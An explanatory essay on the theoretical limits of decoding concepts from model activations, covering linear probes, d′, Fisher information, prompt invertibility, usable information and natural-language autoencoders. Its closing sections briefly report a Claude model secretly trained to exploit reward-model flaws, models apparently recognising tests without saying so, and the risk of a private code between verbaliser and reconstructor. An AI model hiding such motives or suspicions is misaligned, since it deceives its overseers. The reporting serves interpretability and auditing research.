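# Theoretical Limits on Decoding Concepts from Model Activations

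## Probes, population codes and what counts as noise

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activation. Each position in the list is a unit. A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and every token has its own activation at every layer, typically several thousand numbers long. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance. To find out what they contain, researchers train a probe, a much smaller model that predicts some property of the input from them. This property is called the concept, and it might be whether a statement is true or whether a review is favourable. Reading a concept from activations is formally the same problem as reading a stimulus from a population of neurons, so the best performance a probe can reach depends on limits that neuroscientists were studying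 long before anyone probed a language model.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give a typical example of a linear probe. They ran true and false answers to a set of questions through the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the activation h at the last token, a little under halfway through the network. The probe is a vector w with one weight per unit. Its score, wᵀh, is the sum of each unit's value times its weight, and a score above some threshold counts as "true". Other methods are more elaborate. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and some language models can describe another model's activations in words. The term feature decoder covers all of these methods, including linear probes.

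Probing came to machine learning from neuroscience. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace it to brain-imaging work of the early 2000s, which several machine-learning groups took up around 2016. In their definition, which covers both fields, a researcher presents a system with stimuli, records its activity X, and fits a supervised model that relates X to features Y, defined independently of the system. A decoder predicts Y from X, while an encoder predicts X from Y and measures how much of the variation in X the features explain. A decoder can succeed on a feature that explains almost none of the activity, so when two features are equally decodable, only an encoder shows which of them mainly drives the layer. Most probes of artificial networks have been decoders.

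### The population code

A neuron in visual cortex fires more for some stimuli than for others, a dependence that neuroscientists plot as its tuning curve. But its response to the same stimulus varies between presentations, so a single neuron is an unreliable guide to the stimulus. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*, therefore place the information in populations. Because neurons differ in their tuning, each can add information that others lack, and pooling their responses averages out some of the variability.

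*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) reports simultaneous recordings of 273 to 386 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake mice. The mice saw a faint striped pattern drifting in one of eight directions, with hundreds of repeats of each. On average, only 18% of the neurons were tuned to the direction of drift. Another 48% responded to the orientation of the stripes whichever way they moved, and 34% had no appreciable tuning. Yet from the activity in one session, the researchers inferred that an ideal observer using only a weighted sum over the recorded neurons could distinguish two directions about 15° apart on 80% of trials. The researchers kept the untuned neurons in the analysis because a neuron that carries no signal can still share fluctuations with one that does, and a decoder can use the first to cancel noise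 in the second.

How much variability in neural responses harms a decoder depends on its direction in activity space. It does little harm when it is orthogonal to the directions that separate the stimuli. *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish* reports that even neurons highly tuned to one stimulus varied from presentation to presentation, but most of this variability was orthogonal to those directions.

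### Noise in a deterministic network

Cortical noise appears when an experimenter repeats a stimulus and a neuron fires eight times on one trial and three on the next. Networks don't vary like this, and a repeated input produces the same activations apart from rounding differences. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a language model's forward pass, the computation from input to output, is deterministic from run to run. Users get different answers to the same question because the system picks each next token at random from the model's output probabilities. Some rounding differences remain even with that randomness switched off, because the number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers.

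In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of variability in neural responses. They write a stimulus as a pair (s, ν), where s is the variable that matters for the task and ν stands for the nuisance variables, which are everything else about the stimulus. Internal noise is the spread of responses r when s and ν are both fixed, p(r | s, ν). External noise enters when only s is fixed and the nuisance variables change as they do in the world, which gives p(r | s). When an animal identifies an object, for example, the object's position and lighting are nuisance variables, and changes in them make neural responses vary just as internal noise does.

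A network has essentially no internal noise but a great deal of external noise, which comes from variation in its inputs. Activations for the true statements in a dataset differ with topic, length, phrasing and much else, which makes it harder for a truth probe to separate them from false statements. This within-class variation is the counterpart of neural noise. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* to give artificial networks realistic correlated noise. They based the noise's structure on how activations change between clean and modified inputs. Noise based on one naturalistic image modification transferred poorly to other modifications.

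The amount and shape of the noise are thus partly the experimenter's choice. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells*, for example, tests linear decoding of orientation with three nuisance features (phase, spatial period and contrast) either fixed or varying, in all eight combinations. A stimulus set that holds too much fixed can also mislead. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine an experimenter looking for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples, using a variety that is red when ripe and green when unripe. Neurons that respond to colour will look like ripeness neurons, and only a variety that can be ripe and green will expose the mistake. A truth probe trained on a dataset where the true answers happen to be longer has the same defect.

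The comparison with neurons holds for anything that depends only on the two clouds of activations, one for each class. A decoder guessing the class from a single activation has the same task whether the spread within each cloud comes from unreliable neurons or from changes of topic. The two cases differ in whether a better decoder could remove the effect of the spread. Internal noise in a brain destroys information for every possible decoder. In a deterministic network, the spread is a function of the input, so a sufficiently capable decoder could work out the topic and phrasing from the activation and discount them. A limit that applies to every decoder of a brain may therefore apply only to simple decoders of a network. Averaging over repeats of the same input also helps with a brain but not with a deterministic network, which produces the same activations each time. However, researchers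 can record every unit in a network, whereas Kafashan and colleagues had about 330 neurons from an area that holds several hundred thousand.

### Signal direction, within-class covariance and d′

The signal direction is Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation over all inputs that have the concept and μ₀ is the average over all inputs that lack it. The within-class covariance Σ is a matrix with a row and a column for every unit. Its diagonal holds each unit's variance among inputs of the same class. Its off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of units vary together within a class, and correspond to what neuroscientists call noise correlations. If the two classes have different covariances, Σ is their average, weighted by how common each class is.

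Any set of weights w turns the two clouds into two heaps of scores. The heaps' means lie wᵀΔμ apart, and each heap has variance wᵀΣw. Ronald Fisher found in 1936 the weights that make the separation largest relative to the spread:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

(or any multiple of it). The separation these weights achieve, counted in standard deviations, is the discriminability d′, pronounced "d prime":

d′² = Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ

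A change of coordinates shows why. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the space so that within-class variation is equal in every direction. The best readout then runs straight from one mean to the other, and d′ is the distance between them. In the original coordinates, this readout is Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Suppose two units vary independently. The concept shifts the first by 2, with a standard deviation of 2, and the second by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then d′² = 4/4 + 1/0.25 = 5, so d′ is about 2.2. The best weights are 0.5 and 4. The unit with the smaller shift gets eight times the weight because it varies much less. A probe that used Δμ itself as its weights, 2 and 1, would reach a separation of only 1.2 standard deviations. With Gaussian variation, its accuracy would be 73%, compared with 87% for the best weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026)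 notes that the two readouts coincide when both classes have the same spherical covariance, with equal variance in all directions. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), on how language models represent numbers, proves that two sets of embeddings can carry a periodic signal of identical strength and still give vastly different probe accuracies, because their within-class covariances differ.

Accuracy depends on the shape of the variation as well as on d′. If the variation is Gaussian and the two classes share Σ and are equally common, the best threshold lies halfway between the two mean scores, d′/2 standard deviations from each. Its accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it. Under the same assumptions, the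 AUROC is Φ(d′/√2).

| d′ | Accuracy, Φ(d′/2) | AUROC, Φ(d′/√2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 |

Sadeghi and Becker point out that, for classes of this kind, w is the direction of the Bayes-optimal classifier, and no other score of any form, including one from a more complex probe, separates the classes with a higher AUROC.

### Other shapes of variation

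Real activations need not be Gaussian. Since d′ depends only on means and covariances, it is still the best signal-to-noise ratio that a linear readout can reach, but it no longer determines the readout's accuracy. If only the means and the shared covariance are known, a d′ of 4 guarantees just 80% accuracy (by the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality), compared with 98% in the Gaussian case. A linear readout may also no longer be the best one. For example, if the classes are Gaussian with different covariances, the ideal boundary between them is curved, because the spread carries information about the class.

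In the extreme case, the mean responses carry no information. Yang and colleagues describe a model neuron that detects an edge at a particular angle. Swapping black and white flips the sign of its response. If both polarities are equally common, the average response is zero at every angle, so d′ for telling angles apart is also zero. But the variance of the response still depends on the angle, so squaring the response recovers the angle.

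Something similar seems to have happened with a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Whose turn it is acts like the polarity of the edge. It reverses the relation between colour and ownership from one move to the next, so most of the colour signal cancels in the average. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the exact definition of the feature and the dataset.

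In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) compared the linear probe w = Σ⁻¹Δμ with a small nonlinear network on three language models. They appended "True" or "False" to each model's own answers and trained the probes to predict whether the added word was right. The nonlinear probe had a higher AUROC on all three models, with 0.76 against 0.71 on one and leads of 0.08 and 0.10 on the others. They had at least 280 training examples per unit, so a poor estimate of Σ is unlikely to explain the gap. The result doesn't clearly show that correctness itself has a nonlinear code, because the label combines correctness with the appended word, as colour in Othello combines ownership with turn. The nonlinear probe may have computed part of that combination. The scores also depended on the dataset. On the first model, the linear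 probe's AUROC fell from 0.71 on the trivia questions it was trained on to 0.56 on questions about obscure subjects.

### Linear Fisher information

Many of the variables that neuroscientists decode are continuous, such as the direction θ of a drifting pattern. Let f(θ) be the population's mean response and f′(θ) its rate of change. Two directions a small step δθ apart then have means that differ by about f′δθ, and substituting this for Δμ gives d′² ≈ I·δθ², with

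I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

This I is the linear Fisher information. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2015) explains it as the inverse of the variance of the best linear estimator of θ near a given value. It is a lower bound on the full Fisher information, which also includes what nonlinear decoders could extract. The term is used loosely. For example, *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* (2026), a study of model dendrites, applies it to d′² for two separate classes, computed at successive depths.

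Kafashan and colleagues likewise extend I to widely spaced stimuli by defining it as (d′/δθ)². Their 15° threshold assumes an observer who compares two noisy estimates, so accuracy is Φ(d′/√2) and 80% correct requires a d′ of about 1.2. The same population has a d′ of roughly 3.5 for directions 45° apart, which is enough to classify a single response correctly about 96% of the time if the noise is Gaussian.

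Theorists prefer d′² and I to accuracy because the values for two groups of neurons that share no noise can be added. Accuracy levels off near 100%, which hides such gains. For example, doubling d′² from 16 to 32 raises accuracy only from 97.7% to 99.8%.

### Present, readable, used

Information about a concept is present in a layer if any function of the activation, however complicated, predicts the concept better than chance. Pohl and colleagues measure presence as sensitivity, the mutual information between feature and response divided by the entropy of the feature, which gives a value from 0 to 1. Presence is a weak condition. By the data processing inequality, processing cannot add information about the input, so any information present in a late layer was also present in the earlier layers that feed it. Ivanova and colleagues recall that neuroscientists call the resulting trap "decoding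 from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects.

How much information can be read from activations depends on the kind of decoder. Kanitscheider and colleagues note that V1 neurons carry information about faces, but that extracting it takes sophisticated nonlinear processing, so linear Fisher information about faces is low in V1. A decoder's score is therefore only a lower bound on the information present. Pohl and colleagues point out that even if a probe reads one concept better than another, the layer may contain more information about the second, in a form that suits the probe less well. The usual argument for linear probes is that a downstream neuron or layer also starts from a weighted sum. Ivanova and colleagues accept linear probes as a reasonable proxy in many cases, but object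 that most transformations between layers of a language model are nonlinear, as are many computations in dendrites, so a linear probe can understate what the next stage can read.

Information is used if the system's later processing or behaviour depends on it. Pohl and colleagues call this functionality and treat it as a causal property that recordings alone cannot establish. For example, activity may spill over from an area that represents ripeness into a neighbouring area that plays no part in deciding whether to eat an apple. The neighbouring area's activity would still predict both the ripeness and the decision. To rule this out, an experimenter has to intervene. In classic work that Pohl and colleagues cite, electrically stimulating neurons that prefer one direction of motion biased the reported direction towards it.

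In their account, a response that represents a feature should be not only sensitive and functional but also specific, meaning that the feature explains much of the response's variation, and invariant, meaning that other features make little difference to the response once the feature of interest is fixed. Few single studies cover all four, and in their view strong evidence comes only from a combination of them. A high d′ for a linear probe establishes that a concept is present and linearly readable on the dataset in question. It does not establish invariance on other data, and it gives no evidence about whether the model uses the concept. The probe's direction may also be the wrong one for changing the model's behavior. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed activations along various directions to change what the models did, the best probe was not the most effective direction in 59 of 60 combinations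 of model, layer and concept, and the models responded more to directions nearer Δμ.

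## The ceiling set by the input and by the decoder

Activations cannot contain more information about a concept than the text from which the network computes them. Let Y be the concept, X the text and h the activations. With the weights fixed, h depends on X alone, and the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I(· ; ·) is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one variable provides about another, not the linear Fisher information I. The text and activations together contain exactly as much information about Y as the text alone, because anyone who has the text and the network can compute the activations. Together they also contain at least as much information about Y as the activations alone, because extra data cannot reduce information. So the activations cannot contain more information about Y than the text does.

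This holds even for a language model, which has learned a great deal that its prompt does not mention. For example, the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" may reveal that the statement is false, although nothing in the wording does. A reader who knew enough could also work this out from the text alone, and mutual information does not measure how difficult that is. What the model learned in training makes the concept easier to decode but does not add information about it.

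### Why accuracy can rise with depth

By the same inequality, a later layer can't contain more information than the earlier layer's activations at all tokens combined. Probe accuracy still often rises with depth, partly because most probes read a single token, and attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, keeps adding information to that token's activation. At the input, the activation for "bank" reflects only the word and its position. A few layers later, it can also reflect whether the preceding words were about rivers or loans.

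Layers also change the form of the information. Suppose the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is whether they are equal. Both classes have a mean of zero, so d′ is zero, and no linear threshold classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly. Suppose the next layer has two units, max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Their sum is 2 when the numbers are equal and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe that thresholds this sum is always right. The input and the layer each contain exactly one bit about the concept.

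Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, measured such a change in small networks trained to add two quantities, each encoded in the noisy activity of 50 simulated neurons. The ideal result is a posterior, which assigns a probability to every possible sum given the input activity. A linear probe on the hidden layer approximated the posterior better than a linear probe on an unprocessed copy of the input. However, training did not significantly change the gap between linear and nonlinear probes. Untrained nonlinear units can apparently make the posterior somewhat easier to decode linearly, so a rise in linear accuracy with depth is weak evidence that a network has learned to compute the concept.

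### Recovering the prompt

The data processing inequality permits any amount of information loss between text and activation, and several steps in a transformer could cause it. For example, normalisation discards the scale of an activation, and attention averages over tokens. But *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same last-token activation. The theorem covers models that read text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The model's components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. Its initial weights must be drawn from a continuous distribution, and it must be trained for finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

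For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts, using an attention head that attends to the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts identical activations with probability zero. Training does not change this, because a gradient step cannot map a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once. It can fail if two vocabulary items have identical embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and the proof does not cover rounding the weights to a few bits.

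Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from four datasets, compared the activations of about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions. They also found none in versions of several models with weights rounded to four or eight bits.

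They also turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. Because each activation depends only on the current token and those before it, SIPIT can work from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts, taking an average of 28 seconds each. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a variant that searches the continuous space of embeddings and picks a real token only at the end. The variant recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens. Most of its errors were common function words. In the same comparison, the original SIPIT code recovered every prompt. Both methods need the activations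 at all positions. In principle, the activation at the last position is enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

The theorem guarantees that activations differ but sets no minimum size for the difference. In a deterministic network, a difference of 0.001 counts as much toward mutual information as a difference of 10, although internal noise like a brain's would hide the smaller one.

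Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. But injectivity also holds before training, so the last activation of a network with random weights already identifies the prompt, and with it every concept that the prompt determines. An unlimited decoder could reconstruct the prompt and work out the concept from the text, whatever the network had learned. Under the theorem's conditions, information about such a concept is therefore always present, and a probe's success is informative only if the probe is limited in what it can compute.

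### Usable information

Xu and colleagues, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), build this limit into the definition of information. The researcher chooses a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Each decoder f assigns probabilities to the values of Y, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. The smallest loss that any member of the family achieves is

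H_V(Y | h) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | h)]

and the usable information is the improvement over the best decoder that sees no activation at all:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | h)

If a concept is present in half of all inputs, a decoder that doesn't see the activation has a loss of at least 1 bit. If the best linear classifier reaches a loss of 0.3 bits, the activation contains 0.7 bits of linearly usable information about the concept. When the decoder family V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. When V is smaller, usable information can violate the data processing inequality. In the example with two numbers, the information usable by a linear classifier rises from 0 bits at the input to 1 bit at the next layer.

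The same definition applies to regression probes. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that if a probe's predictions are Gaussian with a fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R², the fraction of the target's variance that the probe explains. A linear probe's R² therefore measures usable information for linear decoders.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues argue against limiting the probe's complexity. They use probes to estimate the mutual information between a model's representations and a linguistic property. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, so they recommend using the most powerful probe available, because its bound is the tightest. This advice is sound for estimating mutual information, but if transformers are injective, every layer has the same mutual information with the property as the text does,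 and even a perfect estimate could not distinguish a trained layer from a random one. A powerful probe can also learn the task from its training labels, a problem that control tasks are meant to detect. Restricting the probe has a drawback too, because the result then describes the layer only relative to the chosen family of probes.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Choosing a family of decoders does not settle whether a given score is high. An R² of 0.6 may be close to the most that the input allows, or no more than a crude summary of the input would give. Garg therefore compares every score with two reference points. Let T be the target, X the full input and O a restricted part or description of the input that the researcher chooses in advance. Then

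floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | X)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, so the floor is the R² of the best possible prediction from O, and the ceiling is the R² of the best possible prediction from everything. The ceiling is the counterpart of the data processing inequality for squared error. No probe can beat it on activations that a network computes from X, whether or not the network has been through training. A poor probe can score below the floor, but only a score above the floor is evidence that the activations contain something beyond O. The distance from floor to ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

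(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested the method on small transformers that learn to do meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies. Each input contains estimates of the same effect from 32 studies, along with each estimate's sampling variance σᵢ², the uncertainty due to the study's limited sample. The true effect also varies from study to study, with a variance τ² that the model is never given. The best weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so pooling the studies well requires inferring τ² from the scatter of the estimates. The probe's target is the logarithm of the sum of these weights. O consists of the sampling variances, and X includes both the variances and the estimates. Because Garg designed the simulation, numerical integration gives the floor and ceiling exactly.

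In the training data, sampling noise made up a median of 31% of each study's variance. Garg then tested the models on data where it made up 71%. For the largest model, the results were:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The share recovered did not fall after the shift, and its rise from 0.78 to 0.82 is smaller than the variation between training runs. The raw score alone would make the damage to the representation look severe, because no probe can exceed 0.47 on the shifted data. Conditional probing (Hewitt and colleagues, 2021), which measures how much the activations add to a baseline, would also have been misleading. With linear decoders, this gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom for those decoders fell almost in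 proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33.

Although the share stayed steady, the model's predictions got worse relative to those of an oracle that knows τ². The model's error was 3% above the oracle's on the original data, but about twice the oracle's on the shifted data. Some of this gap is unavoidable because τ² is harder to infer from the shifted data. Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing τ², so the size of the avoidable part is unclear.

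The share also depends on the decoder used to set the ceiling. When the probe, the floor and the ceiling all used linear decoders, the ceiling on the original data dropped from 0.82 to 0.63 and the share rose from 0.78 to 0.95. A linear decoder could therefore extract nearly as much from the layer as from Garg's statistical summary of the input, but in both cases much less than an ideal decoder could extract from the input itself.

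Headroom can disappear in two ways. Suppose T depends on O and on a hidden variable Z, as the pooled weight depends on τ². If T barely changes with Z, then O predicts it almost perfectly and the floor rises towards the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. If the input reveals little about Z, the ceiling falls towards the floor, which Garg calls weak identification. Each has its own bound:

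headroom ≤ E[L² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² I(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

L is the fastest rate at which T can change with Z for a given O, and M is the most that T can change over the range of Z. Mutual information is measured in nats. In the meta-analysis, the floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling fell by 0.36, so weak identification caused most of the loss.

Floors can differ just as much between real datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The raw R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But sequencing depth, which determines the measurement noise, predicted the target with an R² of 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second. The model recovered similar shares of the headroom on the two datasets, 57% and 52%.

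### Four published probes reconsidered

Garg then applied the method to four well-known studies of language models and Othello. In most of these cases nobody can calculate the ceiling, so Garg set it to 1. For the language models, the floor comes from decoders that learn from the same training examples as the probe but see only counts of short sequences of letters or words in the text, with no access to the model. Such counts preserve much of the information in a short text, so the floor mostly reflects how much of that information the decoders can learn to use from the examples. A probe that scores above the floor benefits from the model's knowledge or its computation.

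| Target | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.70–0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in the US (R²) | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 | −0.17 to 0.04 |
| Othello, black/white/empty, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, mine/theirs/empty, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
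| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Age, gender, education and status of users (accuracy) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | −0.24 to 0.27 |

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are. This holds up on a world scale, even though spelling alone explains 61% of the variance. It does not hold up for New York City, where many place names include a borough or a number. There, the larger model's score is within the margin of error of the spelling-only score, and the smaller model's is below the spelling-only score.

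For Othello, the decoders that set the floor receive a record of who placed each disc and when, but they never apply the rule that flips discs. They reach 80% accuracy. The linear probe for black and white reaches 74%, which is well above the chance level of 46% but below the floor. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers 92% of the headroom, so the effect of the flips is linearly readable when the labels are relative to the player about to move. The choice of floor matters, because the black-and-white probe recovers 33% of the headroom above a cruder floor that uses only the square's position and the move number.

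The truth probes of Marks and Tegmark show why it can help to test a probe on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Within datasets of statements such as "fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", the wording of the numbers predicts the label with 97–99% accuracy, so a high probe score there is uninformative. On Spanish translations, those wording cues predict the label no better than chance, but a probe trained on the number comparisons still scores 0.97.

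Chen and colleagues (2024) had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a chat model. Decoders that saw only the users' messages did about as well. The conversations came from language models playing users with given attributes, so the text was full of cues to those attributes. The decoders also partly learned the writing style of the model playing the user, and their accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when they were tested on conversations by a different model from the one they were trained on. The chat model may still represent its users, but these scores are not evidence for or against that.

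Garg's normalised scores depend on accurate estimates of the floor and ceiling. Underestimating the floor makes a probe look better than it is. Setting the ceiling to 1 usually makes it look worse, and the two errors may not cancel. When the floor and ceiling are close together, small differences in the raw score also produce large differences in the normalised score. For example, one of the user probes scores two points below its floor and gets a normalised score of −0.78. For brains, the ceiling is not a strict limit. Garg applied the method to recordings from an animal's somatosensory cortex, where neurons may receive information that the experimenters did not measure.

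### The copycat network

A high normalised score can also come from a layer that only copies its input. Such a layer contains everything in X, so an ideal decoder would reach the ceiling from it. A high score shows that the layer retains information beyond O, but if the probe is powerful, it does not show that the network has done anything with that information.

Orhan and Ma (2017) trained a network to estimate a stimulus from two noisy cues, then froze its hidden layer and attached it to a new network that received a third cue. The new network combined all three cues optimally, which seemed to show that the hidden layer represented the posterior, including the uncertainty about the stimulus that remained after the first two cues. Kalburge and Lengyel replaced the hidden layer with a "copycat" that passes the two cues through unchanged, and the three-cue network worked just as well. The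 posterior is a function of the cues, so any layer that preserves them passes any test of sufficiency, that is, of whether the posterior can be decoded. Kalburge and Lengyel use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a computation from such a test.

They therefore add a test of minimality, in a framework they call the functional information bottleneck. One nonlinear probe tries to decode the posterior from the hidden layer, and another tries to reconstruct the input. If the layer represents the posterior, rather than just containing enough information to compute it, the first probe should do well and the second should do badly. As a benchmark for success, Kalburge and Lengyel constructed a layer that encodes only the posterior.

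The trained networks failed the test. In the cue task and the addition task, the posterior could be decoded well from them, but they had compressed their inputs no more than the copycat. Networks that tracked a changing quantity discarded some older inputs, but less than an optimal filter would, and the posterior was harder to decode from them than from a copycat with equal memory. Cutting these networks from 13 hidden units to 5 did not make their code for uncertainty more faithful.

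If different prompts never share an activation, no layer of a transformer can be strictly minimal, because every layer preserves the whole prompt. Like usable information, the test for minimality makes sense only relative to a class of decoders. Kalburge and Lengyel suggest that if only a very large probe can reconstruct the input, simpler downstream circuits may in practice be insensitive to the irrelevant detail. They also define a weaker standard, in which a layer may keep everything as long as one linear projection of its activations isolates the posterior. Their networks did not consistently meet this standard either, but an injective network could.

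### A decoder that writes prose

Some feature decoders are far more powerful than any of these probes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one developed at Anthropic. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor do this accurately. Before reinforcement learning, when the two models have been trained only on summaries of text, the reconstructions typically explain 30–40% of the variance in activations. By the end of training, they explain 60–80%.

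Unlike a probe, the reconstructor is an encoder, so the verbaliser is rewarded only for describing things that account for much of the activation. But the objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser could develop a private code with the reconstructor. It could also copy the input, and it does sometimes quote from it, although its descriptions are too short to reproduce the long texts used in training. Finally, it could infer things from the activation that the original model never inferred, which is the same problem as with an unlimited decoder.

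Fraser-Taliente and colleagues test whether the descriptions contain a private code by rewriting them. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely reduces the quality of the reconstruction, so the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning. As training proceeds, the descriptions also do better on five tests with known answers, though some gains are small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing versions of the method but do not show that it reveals anything a reader of the text would miss.

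Individual claims in the descriptions are often wrong. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to verify single claims.

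Editing a description can test whether its content affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, this eliminated "rabbit" as the rhyme and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, although only about half of the attempts succeeded cleanly. In another case, the model was asked for an odd number but gave an even one because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random change to the activation did. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it did not work simply by making a word more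 likely. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Some descriptions concern things that nobody can check directly, such as whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated these by changing the circumstances and checking whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions referred to a test in two ordinary coding sessions (4%), and in both the user was designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model's output never mentioned one. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. These results support comparisons between conditions, but the rates do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

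The decoder's own knowledge is the hardest source of error to exclude. In one experiment, researchers secretly trained a Claude model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The training data included documents about a fictional study of these flaws. Automated auditors using the autoencoder could identify the hidden motive without access to those documents, and some of its descriptions named the study. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so it could have supplied the name from its own weights. A comparison between layers suggests that the activations also contributed. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits of the model but not the reward models behind them. Earlier work had likewise found the relevant feature only at the earlier layer.

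## How correlated variation limits what can be decoded

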